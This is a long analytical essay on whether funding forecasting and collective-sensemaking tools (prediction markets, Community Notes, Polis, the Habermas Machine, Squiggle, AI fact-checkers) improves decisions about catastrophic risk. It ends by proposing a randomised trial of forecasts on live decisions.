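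Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket has paid 4% on selected long-running markets since September 2025. No market lasting many years has run its full course with interest, so Maresca simulated the effect with language models as traders. Lengthening a market from four days to two years made prices less accurate. Interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of the traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. Without interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points of bias, far less than the 4.7–10.9 points that an earlier study found on a real exchange, so the simulated traders may not behave much like people.

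Interest removes the penalty for waiting but adds little reward for being right. In the ten-year example, a trader who earns 4% on the position gets the bond's return plus 0.2% a year. For that extra 0.2%, the trader has to study the question, pay any fees, and risk the exchange failing or settling the contract wrongly. Polymarket's scheme may even draw money away from correcting prices because, as Gebele and Matthes point out, traders might collect the reward by holding both sides of an eligible market.

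Long horizons don't explain every error. When Kalshi's price implied a 34% chance of a bird flu pandemic in 2025, anyone who thought the chance was 5% could have bought "no" at about 66 cents and expected a 44% return within about a year. The price stayed that high, which suggests that traders were putting too little money into correcting such mistakes, or that the contract's wording let it resolve "yes" more easily than the headline implied.

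Even if a market pays interest, someone who bets correctly on human extinction will never collect. After a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the exchange may be closed and a dollar may buy very little. Traders who understand this will pay less for "yes" than the true probability warrants, which could make the price too low. The price could also be too high, because nobody wants to tie up money betting against the catastrophe. An official can't tell from the price which error is larger.

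### Conditional markets

A conditional market takes bets on an outcome under a particular policy and returns everyone's money if the policy isn't adopted. Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system he called futarchy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that the market for a rejected policy must close without a result, so nobody can score its price for accuracy.

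The prices can also mislead people about a policy's effect, as forecasts about border closures could. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of facing a serious threat and otherwise faces a mild one. Its government can tell which threat it faces and decides whether to send troops to the border.

| Threat | Chance the government sends troops | Chance of war with troops | Chance of war without |
|---|---|---|---|
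| Serious | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Mild | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Suppose sending troops to a border makes war less likely whether or not the threat is serious, but the government mostly sends them when it is. Well-informed traders would then price war at about 16 cents if troops are sent and 4 cents if they aren't. An official who read those prices as effects would keep the troops at home and raise the risk of war. If the government decided at random instead, the correct prices would be about 7 cents with troops and 10 cents without, and the difference would reflect the effect of sending them. Governments are unlikely to make border defence decisions at random, but they might randomise smaller ones.

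Letting the prices make the decision creates further problems. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that traders can gain by misreporting what they know to manipulate the choice. Someone with good evidence for an unpopular policy may also see no point in betting on it, since the exchange will cancel the trade if the policy isn't chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that always choosing the option with the best price can undermine traders' incentive to be honest, and that adding some randomness to the choice can restore it.

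### What the defenders can claim

Prediction markets have reached readers that grant-funded platforms rarely did. Fan and colleagues report that Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats. Federal Reserve economists have studied Kalshi because they regard it as useful to the Fed. The exchanges have stayed open without grants, and sports bettors fund much of the infrastructure that also supports markets on inflation and elections.

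This is strong evidence that people pay attention to prices, but weaker evidence that prices improve their decisions. No official has publicly credited a price with changing a decision about a war or a pandemic. Philanthropists have little reason to fund another market on elections or interest rates, because the exchanges already cover those subjects with far more money than any grant.

Manifold, the philanthropically backed play-money site, lets users write their own questions, including ones too obscure to make money for an exchange. Play money can't earn interest elsewhere, so a user who makes a long bet gives up only the chance to make other bets on the site. These are advantages for distant questions about AI, but users have less to lose by being careless. A critic of forecasting grants who was once the site's top-ranked forecaster thinks it mostly gives people an enjoyable game that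 feels useful. Manifold's supporters have not documented any decision about catastrophic risk that its prices changed, and a few million dollars of philanthropy contributed little to the growth of commercial trading.

A funder could instead pay traders to correct a particular price, as DARPA planned to do. Suppose again that the ten-year risk has a true chance of 1% and a price of 3 cents. To give a trader an expected profit of $100,000 for finding this out, the funder would have to buy 5 million "yes" contracts for $150,000. The funder could in principle collect $5 million if the disaster came, so the trader on the other side would have to lock up $4.85 million for ten years. For the same expected cost, the funder could pay a panel of forecasters to study the question and explain their reasoning, and they wouldn't have to put up any money.

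## Judging tools for collective sensemaking

Some epistemic infrastructure is meant to help groups find points of agreement, put numbers on their assumptions or check claims. These tools produce no forecasts, so evaluators can't compute Brier scores for them and have to look instead at what people share, believe or decide after using them.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a principle called bridging.

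Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how X applies it. Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a program fits this formula to all of them:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *r* × *v*.

Here *m* is the average rating, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, and *h* is the note's helpfulness. The program also infers a scale of opinion from the ratings and places the rater at *r* and the note at *v*, so the product of *r* and *v* is positive when both lean the same way. If only one side likes a note, that product accounts for the praise and *h* stays low. X displays a note if *h* reaches 0.40 and *v* is close enough to the middle of the scale, subject to some further checks.

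The formula also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, as if each had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If people rate a note 0.6 higher than the other terms predict, its *h* after *k* ratings is 0.6 × *k*/(*k* + 9), so it needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. This keeps X from displaying a note because a few friends voted for it, but it also delays notes while they collect ratings.

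A note's effect depends largely on that delay. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin et al., 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. It compared each of those with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes cut reposts after they appeared by 46.1%, but total reposts by only 11.6%, because most sharing had already happened.

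| Time before the note appeared | Reposts after the note | Total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found that notes reduced spread by 62%. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that people would delete their misleading posts. So there is good causal evidence that Community Notes changes behaviour, which the government forecasting platforms lack.

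Most Community Notes on X appear late or not at all. The median time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). X displays only about 9% of the notes people propose, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of the notes displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared as their ratings changed.

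Community Notes cover contested subjects poorly. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it identified about the American midterms. If notes cut total reposts by 11.6% and reached 6.9% of equally popular false posts, they would prevent about 0.8% of all reposts of those claims. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years and subjects. Meta has adopted a similar system, and *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that on Instagram it covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

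COVID-19 vaccination is the closest Community Notes comes to a documented use on a catastrophic risk. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. This finding does not show whether anyone got vaccinated because of a note.

### Polis and vTaiwan

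Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people. Organisers write short statements, and participants agree, disagree or pass on each one. Participants can also add their own statements. Polis turns the votes into a table of people and statements, finds the main patterns of disagreement, and sorts people who voted alike into groups. It then reports which statements divide the groups and which ones they agree on.

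*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "group informed consensus" for opinions likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose one group has 800 participants and another has 200. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 76% support overall. A statement supported by 70% of each group has 70% overall, so it would rank lower in an ordinary poll, but it is the better candidate for a compromise.

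The opinion groups that Polis reports depend partly on choices that participants never see. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with 6.9 million votes. The software can report only two to five groups, however many exist. Organisers choose the opening statements and decide which new ones to accept, and participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Polis also computes each new grouping from the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the final result from the votes alone. Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the votes themselves before presenting the groups as a finding about the public.

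Taiwan has the best-known record with these tools. After protesters occupied its parliament in 2014, the civic technology community g0v built vTaiwan, a process with proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation stages. vTaiwan used Polis mainly in the opinion stage. In one of its first cases, more than 4,000 people spent four weeks setting the agenda for a public meeting on Uber. The government then regulated the company.

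g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* counts 26 cases by the end of February 2018, of which 80%, or about 21, led to "some decisive government action". Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, co-written by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, gives 28 issues in total and the same percentage. Nearly all of vTaiwan's cases therefore came in its first three years or so.

Both counts come from people involved in the project, and neither shows what the government would have done without it. Regulators would have had to deal with Uber eventually, for example. *vTaiwan*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, offers some evidence that the process made a difference, since it describes the process as taking on issues that had stalled in the ordinary legislative system. A case-by-case history of how long each issue had been stuck would be more convincing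 than the 80% figure.

vTaiwan's decline is easier to explain. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations. The Polis developers say the responsible agencies must take part, but officials can attend a meeting without acting on it. *Plurality*, by Tang and others, also attributes the decline to the heavy workload for volunteers, the narrow range of subjects and the pandemic, which stopped face-to-face meetings. The official platform Join, which requires officials to respond to any proposal with enough support, still attracted about 11,000 visitors a day.

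vTaiwan's later work is much closer to the subject of catastrophic risk, but much smaller. In December 2024 it held a consultation on AI regulation, in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 came to a workshop, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Polis divided the voters into five groups, an average of about 21 people each, which is very few for describing public opinion in a country of 23 million.

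Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its 2022 climate assembly, and Anthropic used Polis with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for a language model. Both consultations dealt with dangerous subjects, but there is no evidence that either reduced a risk.

The most suggestive case comes from Libya, where the UN mediator Stephanie Williams used Remesh, another tool for large online dialogues, to hear from people on both sides of the war. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) notes that the two sides' military commission agreed to a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue. But the commission was already negotiating, so the timing alone can't show that the dialogue helped. A record of negotiators changing a position after reading the results would be much stronger evidence.

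### The Habermas Machine

People write the statements in Polis, while the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, generates them. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his theory of public reasoning.

In one form of AI mediation, each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people in a large British experiment preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference, but an AI mediator can also serve many more groups than a human one.

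*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and assumes they are already informed. On a subject like engineered pandemics, a group could warmly endorse a statement that contains a mistaken estimate. The machine has no known use in a decision about catastrophic risk, although the experiment was designed to test the method, not to advise anyone.

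### Software for explicit estimates

Guesstimate and Squiggle, the tools from QURI, do arithmetic on ranges. For example, an official might need 10 to 40 million doses of a drug at $5 to $20 a dose. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives a cost of $50 million to $800 million, but the two quantities are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the values follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, the 90% range for the total is about $75 million to $530 million, with an average of $240 million. An official could use that average as *C* in the cost-loss rule.

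The software handles the arithmetic, but users must supply the ranges. If the true price is $60 a dose, the output will mislead them. Fatebook, Sage's prediction-recording tool, partly addresses this weakness by letting users enter probabilities, mark the outcomes later and see how well calibrated they are. Metaforecast, also from QURI, is a search engine for forecasts published on other platforms.

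Known use of Squiggle is small. Ozzie Gooen, QURI's founder, reported that over several months 30 people outside his team ran 168 tasks on Squiggle AI, which uses language models to write Squiggle estimates. About 20 people attended three workshops. He said the tool had cut his own time for building a model from two or three hours to 10–30 minutes, but warned that its estimates tend to be overconfident. According to Longterm Wiki, people have also used Squiggle for about 300 hours of work on estimates by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and to model when advanced AI will arrive.

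A tool with few users could still be worth its cost if it helped one grantmaker decide how to spend $50 million. But there is no known case of a decision about a catastrophic risk that relied on any of these four tools. The use of private spreadsheets rarely becomes public, so a funder who wants evidence would have to ask users which decisions their models changed.

### AI fact-checkers

In 2026, Coefficient Giving requested proposals for AI reasoning tools, which belong to a field some funders call AI for epistemics. Projects from that round are still new, so trials of existing fact-checkers are a better guide for now.

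Community Notes has provided a large natural test since September 2025, when X began letting AI systems propose notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared one such system with human writers. X displayed 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but raters judged 1.12% of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human ones. The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and X's scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. When the researchers adjusted for this, they found that the AI's notes did better than the human average.

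AI writers have since become central to the system. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X's owner, SpaceXAI, report that AI writers helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86%. The company's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. It was also the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts that both it and another writer covered. The 2023 results suggest that speed matters a great deal, but Miller and colleagues did not measure whether faster AI notes reduced sharing.

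The time volunteers have to rate notes now limits what AI writers can add. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) finds that people and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%.

DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found two other obstacles. Many government sites block bots, so hers often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. Accurate notes also may never appear. When influencers claimed that officials were rigging the Los Angeles mayoral count, the Associated Press and state officials disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote corrections, but none got through the rating process.

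None of these trials tested whether an AI fact-checker improved a decision about a catastrophic risk. A new epidemic would probably present the same obstacles, because the facts would be hours old, the best evidence might be on health department sites that bots can't read, and people might already disagree along party lines about what to believe.

### Capture and sameness

A group could take over a system like Community Notes by coordinating its ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted, and research showing that accounts could fake agreement between opposing sides by rating strategically. X's main defence is to publish the code and the ratings, which makes it easier for outsiders to discover an attack afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

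X itself may be a greater concern. DiResta found that six accounts belonging to the company dominated AI note writing. Miller and colleagues reply that human raters still decide which notes appear, and that the Community Writer uses the same public interface, quotas and checks as any other AI writer. They also published its code. This is a good answer to the fear that X could push through a note that raters dislike, but it doesn't address influence over what raters see. The Community Writer learns from notes that people previously found helpful and deletes its own when early ratings suggest they will fail, so it will tend to avoid claims that past raters rejected, including true ones.

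In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some volunteers may have stopped writing notes altogether because the AI was writing them first. Counting how many experienced writers left after September 2025 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Critics of the Habermas Machine worry more that it could make people's views too similar. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should aim at agreement. The designers reply that the system's statements incorporated dissenting views and did not simply side with the majority. They also point out in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that the system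 could instead describe where a group agrees and where it still disagrees.

For catastrophic risk, a statement that describes a disagreement would be far more useful than one that everyone can endorse. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament could all have agreed that AI poses some risk of extinction. But an official deciding whether to buy a safeguard would need to know that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, and why.

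## Deciding whether to fund more, and how to test it

In April 2026, a few weeks after Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

Abramovitch says that forecasting's supporters, like blockchain enthusiasts, start with a tool they like and then look for somewhere to use it. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions or subsidise markets on them, but most of the money went to platforms and software.

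He also argues that about $100 million in spending should be enough to produce visible results. Other causes have them, such as hens that no longer live in cages, or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Funding a long shot makes sense only if the funder stops when it doesn't work. Abramovitch thinks forecasting kept its funding because it had become part of the culture of effective altruism, and because a game that rewards being right makes players feel they are doing good.

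The lack of public success stories counts against forecasting only to the extent that successes would have become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that forecasting has changed important decisions. If such changes had an 80% chance of producing a clear public case, finding none should lower that belief to about 17%. If the chance were only 30%, the belief should fall to about 41%. Companies and security agencies keep their decisions secret, and almost no programme recorded what officials intended before they saw a forecast, so a success could easily have left no trace. The record is a good reason to doubt the past grants, but a weaker reason to think that forecasts can't change decisions, because hardly anyone measured whether they did.

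Abramovitch may be right about the culture around forecasting but wrong about its value, since people can enjoy something that works. His explanation matters if funders held forecasting to a lower standard than other causes. That is less likely to happen now that Coefficient Giving makes its forecasting grants through its other funds, where staff can compare them directly with other work.

### How well the replies hold up

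Supporters reply that the field is young. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded* notes that the field's first generation of researchers, including Tetlock and Hanson, is still working. The Forecasting Research Institute had operated for little more than three years when the dispute began. This is a fair defence of the institute's expert panel, because most of the panel's questions haven't resolved.

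Lack of time is a poor defence of forecasting platforms for governments and companies, which have had many years. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built the software for INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, has worked on such platforms with more than 150 organisations since 2006. The founder says that no client ever left because the forecasts were inaccurate, and that clients left because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, sometimes to avoid admitting a mistake. The founder sells forecasting software and so has a reason to blame the customers, but a seller gains little by saying that customers don't use the product. More time alone won't persuade employees to take part or managers to use the results.

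Another reply is that poor returns on past grants don't mean the next one would be wasted. If $100 million had bought only $10 million of benefits, a further $10 million that raised the benefits to $30 million would still be worth spending. Abramovitch answers that supporters of any failing project can claim it only needs better distribution, and that people adopted chatbots without much persuasion. His critics point to seat belts and childproof medicine caps, which did need campaigns and laws. But there was direct evidence that seat belts save lives, while forecasters have strong evidence of their accuracy on short-range questions but no comparable evidence that forecasts improve decisions.

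The institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, thinks forecasting should be compared with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. He has found most evaluations of such organisations disappointing. Their benefits are hard to measure too, but that is no reason for a funder to choose forecasting over them. Abramovitch suggests first measuring how often people cite or look up the work.

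One reader went further, arguing that Rosenberg's case depended mostly on AI, so forecasting should compete with all other spending on AI safety. Rosenberg broadly agreed. That comparison is demanding because AI companies' own tests prompted their 2025 biological safeguards, years before the institute's panel expected models to reach the relevant ability. A funder choosing between better tests and another panel would have good reason to prefer the tests.

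*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded* also defends the platforms as public goods. It compares Metaculus and Manifold to Wikipedia, which was a better investment than a team of encyclopedia writers would have been. It says that tens of thousands of people read the two sites every day. Readership shows that people find the sites interesting, but not that they had a decision to make. Forecasts also expire, whereas a good encyclopedia article can stay useful for years.

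In 2024, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* judged that Metaculus and INFER delivered little publicly observable impact per dollar for decision-makers. A Swift Centre representative would still pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep core platforms running, but not the millions that funders spent on developing them.

The most concrete case in the dispute involves one conference venue, Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. Someone who uses prediction markets every week told Abramovitch that he had used prices on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating it and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. He didn't say what he would have done without the prices. Another commenter warned that such prices are probably too low because a nuclear attack could make winnings worthless. If an attack had a 25% chance of doing so, traders would pay about three quarters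 of the true probability, so a price of 3% would imply a probability of 4%. Abramovitch found the Lighthaven example interesting but didn't change his mind.

Platforms and decision support are different investments, and most of the evidence in the dispute concerns platforms. Decision support means working with a particular official on a particular choice. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* attributes much of the failure to forecasting questions that officials never asked, and the founder of Cultivate Labs wants research on how to make leaders commit in advance to acting on a forecast. The founder adds that even an $8 million grant doesn't go far in Washington, where getting a meeting may require hiring former senior officials and a contract can take months. Sempere (2026) argues in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*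 that investors in a company's shares are already acting on their forecast, whereas someone has to connect a prediction market's price to a decision.

Forecasting may also help identify talented people. Supporters cite a former top Manifold trader who joined METR, and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*. A lawyer said he would never have worked with Epoch AI without his Metaculus record. Abramovitch suspects that able people do well at both forecasting and other work, and noted that the lawyer's work at Epoch AI involved forecasting. An employer could cheaply test whether forecasting records improve hiring by showing applicants' records to a random half of its hiring panels and comparing the new employees' performance a year later. Even if the records helped, a tournament every year or two would supply them for a small fraction of what the platforms cost.

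### How many decisions would pay for it

In the earlier worked example, informing one decision about a $20 million safeguard was worth $0.4 million if officials acted on one high forecast in ten. At that rate, a $50 million programme has to inform 125 such decisions to pay for itself.

| Share of high forecasts that officials act on | Value of informing one decision | Decisions needed to repay $50 million |
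|---|---|---|
| All | $4 million | 13 |
| Half | $2 million | 25 |
| One in ten | $0.4 million | 125 |
| One in fifty | $0.08 million | 625 |

Very few of those decisions would change. In the example, a fifth of the forecasts are high enough to justify the safeguard, and officials act on one in ten of those, so the expected number of changes from 125 decisions is 125 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2.5. Each change saves $20 million on average, so two or three would repay the whole programme, but the public record contains no well-documented change of that size.

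The same example suggests spending additional money on getting officials to act on forecasts, rather than on making the forecasts more accurate. Each informed decision would be worth about $1.2 million if the forecasts became perfect and officials still acted one time in ten, or if the forecasts stayed the same and officials acted three times in ten. Perfect forecasts are impossible, but it may be possible to persuade officials to act two more times in ten.

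A broader calculation gives much less certain answers. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested multiplying an organisation's spending by the share that forecasts inform, and then by how much forecasts improve that share. She was confident that the people in the dispute could name organisations with some interest in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that money and made it 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. If both figures were 0.1%, they would be worth $100,000 a year. Abramovitch distrusts such calculations because people are bad at estimating small percentages.

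A programme to prevent catastrophes can break even by reducing risk by an amount too small to measure. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a $100 million programme pays for itself by cutting the probability by one in 100,000, say from 1% to 0.999%. A researcher would need about 1.5 billion comparable worlds with the programme and as many without it to detect that difference. Almost any project with a plausible story about catastrophe passes this break-even test. A programme that wrongly reassured officials could also raise the probability by one in 100,000 without anyone noticing.

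Breaking even is also too low a bar for a philanthropist with other uses for the money. If a donor can save a life for $5,000 by preventing malaria, $50 million would save 10,000 lives. To match that, a forecasting programme would have to cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points. No study could detect a reduction that small either, but researchers can measure whether forecasts change officials' decisions.

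### How officials respond to probabilities

Experiments on officials have mostly tested how they read evidence, not whether receiving a forecast changes what they do. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the common objection that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific and encourage rash action. Its participants were 407 national security officials, mostly American officers of about colonel's rank, at two military colleges.

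At one college, 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some, chosen at random, saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and the others saw numbers, such as 65%. They all rated their support for acting, and for waiting until they knew more, on a scale from 1 to 7. At the other college, 199 officials read only the hostage scenario.

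Officials at the second college were more cautious when probabilities were given as numbers. Their support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the first college, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. In a sample of the public, the drop was 0.45 points. So Friedman and colleagues have good evidence against the worry that numbers make officials rash, but their evidence that numbers make officials cautious comes mostly from one scenario.

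When the proposed action is a precaution, waiting for better information can increase the risk. An official who waits after reading a 2% forecast of a pandemic, for example, may leave the country without vaccine. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a stockpile or an evacuation in place of a raid. Doing so would be an inexpensive way to learn how to present forecasts of catastrophes.

Friedman and colleagues also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and this effect was largest among the least accurate people. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

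Officials also tend to give weak evidence too much weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes. Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. The researchers then showed them two study results, one of which was randomly much better or much worse than they had expected, with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none. Participants then gave their probabilities again.

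Someone who weighs evidence correctly revises an estimate by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate),

where *k* is close to 1 when the result is much more precise than the person's own belief and close to 0 when it is much less precise. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points and a study finds 4. If the study and the official's belief are equally precise, *k* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 3. If the study's variance is four times as large, *k* is 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.4. Participants changed *k* too little when the precision changed, and they moved further for good news than for bad. Together these habits could make them expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, with a 95% range 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher hopes and more confidence than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

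People came closer to the rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent margin of error. Forecasting teams could similarly try telling officials how many people forecast and how far apart their answers were. Officials under real pressure might do worse than the participants, who had chosen to attend workshops on evaluation or had stopped at a table near a cafeteria, and who mostly received a chocolate or a coffee for their time.

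Vivalt and Coville describe the closest precedent for a trial of forecasts, an experiment with mayors. Researchers told mayors that reminder letters improve tax collection, gave them template letters, and checked whether the policy went into effect. The results suggested that policymakers want such evidence and act on it. The templates may have mattered as much as the evidence, since they removed most of the work of adopting the policy.

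*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025), a Japanese study, is less encouraging. In a trial with 808 people, paying participants to walk more added about 1,000 steps a day, while offering donations to charity instead added none. The local officials and company employees in a survey of 2,400 people greatly overestimated the effect of donations. In a separate test of policy choices, policymakers also valued results other than extra steps, so an accurate forecast of one result may not change their decisions.

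In the 2026 dispute, Vivalt said she knew of no randomised trials of forecasts' impact, and that she was working on one.

### A trial on live decisions

A trial should measure what officials do with a forecast that reaches them before they decide. It could run as follows.

1. Ask many organisations to nominate decisions they have to make within the next few months, such as a health department's vaccine order or a foundation's grant. Exclude any decision that a law or budget has already settled, and prefer those whose outcome will be known within a year or two.
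2. Have each team write down its intended choice, its own probability for the event, and the probability at which it would choose differently. The cost-loss rule can help with the threshold. Someone outside the organisation should store these answers with the date.
3. Forecast the event for every decision, and keep the decisions where the forecast and the team's own probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the safeguard example, a forecast of 2% would qualify and one of 0.25% would not.
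4. Choose at random which teams receive the forecast, together with the reasoning and the threshold. Give the other teams a briefing of the same length that contains no probabilities, so that extra attention doesn't get the credit. Randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk.
5. Record each final choice. Someone who doesn't know which teams had the forecast should judge whether it differs from the intended one.
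6. When the outcomes are known, score the forecasts, including those that control teams never saw. Then compare what the two groups' choices cost them.

Withholding a warning of a deadly event would be wrong, so the organisers should agree in advance on a danger level above which they will send the forecast to everyone and drop that decision from the comparison.

Teams often change their minds without a forecast, so the trial has to compare two rates of change. If a share *p*₁ of control teams and a share *p*₂ of teams with forecasts change their decisions, each group needs about

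7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

decisions. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 decisions per group.

| Share of control teams that change | Share of teams with forecasts that change | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
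| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 50% | 36 |

Step 3 makes the trial feasible. If officials act on one high forecast in ten and a fifth of forecasts are high, forecasts change 2% of all decisions. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 decisions per group. Among only the decisions where the forecast crosses the threshold, forecasts change 10%, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 290 per group.

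The organisers would have to screen about 2,900 decisions to find those 580. Bots cost $1.40 a question, so forecasting them all would cost about $4,000. Most of the expense would be staff time to record intentions and thresholds. If that cost $1,000 per decision, the screening would come to $2.9 million, well below the $8–10 million that Coefficient Giving planned for its last funding round. The trial needs more decisions if each team supplies several, because a team that distrusts one forecast will probably distrust the next. With five decisions per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it would need 80% more, or about 520 per group.

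### When there are too few decisions

Decisions about engineered pandemics are too rare for the main trial, so it has to use more ordinary decisions. The trial can still show whether officials act on forecasts and which ways of presenting them work. Funders could also start by testing forecasts on their own grant decisions. Coefficient Giving's staff already write predictions about their grants, and it could randomise which proposals get an independent forecast before staff decide.

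When there are fewer decisions to study, organisers can use a finer measure than whether a plan changed, such as how far officials moved their own probability towards the forecast or how much money they added to a budget. If the forecast shifts such a measure by half a standard deviation, about 63 teams per group are enough to detect the effect. A shift in belief is weaker evidence than a different choice, though, because people often change their opinion without changing their plan.

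Another option is to give everyone the forecasts but randomise the starting date. If twenty health departments join over two years in random order, each department's decisions before it joins provide a comparison. Departments are also more likely to agree to a delay than to being left out.

Decisions that come once in a decade can be evaluated only through case studies, but a little preparation would make those studies much more convincing. A ministry could file its draft plan and decision threshold before it receives the forecast. An independent evaluator would then compare the final plan with the draft, look for other news that might explain any change, and see what a similar country did without the forecast.

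Small trials can mislead in both directions. If a trial has 40 decisions per group and eight change in each, the measured effect is zero, but the true effect could be a rise or fall of up to about 17 percentage points. A small trial is therefore a fair test only of a service that promises a large effect. A funder can reasonably require such a service to run one, since 36 decisions per group are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of decisions that change.

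### Results that should end the funding

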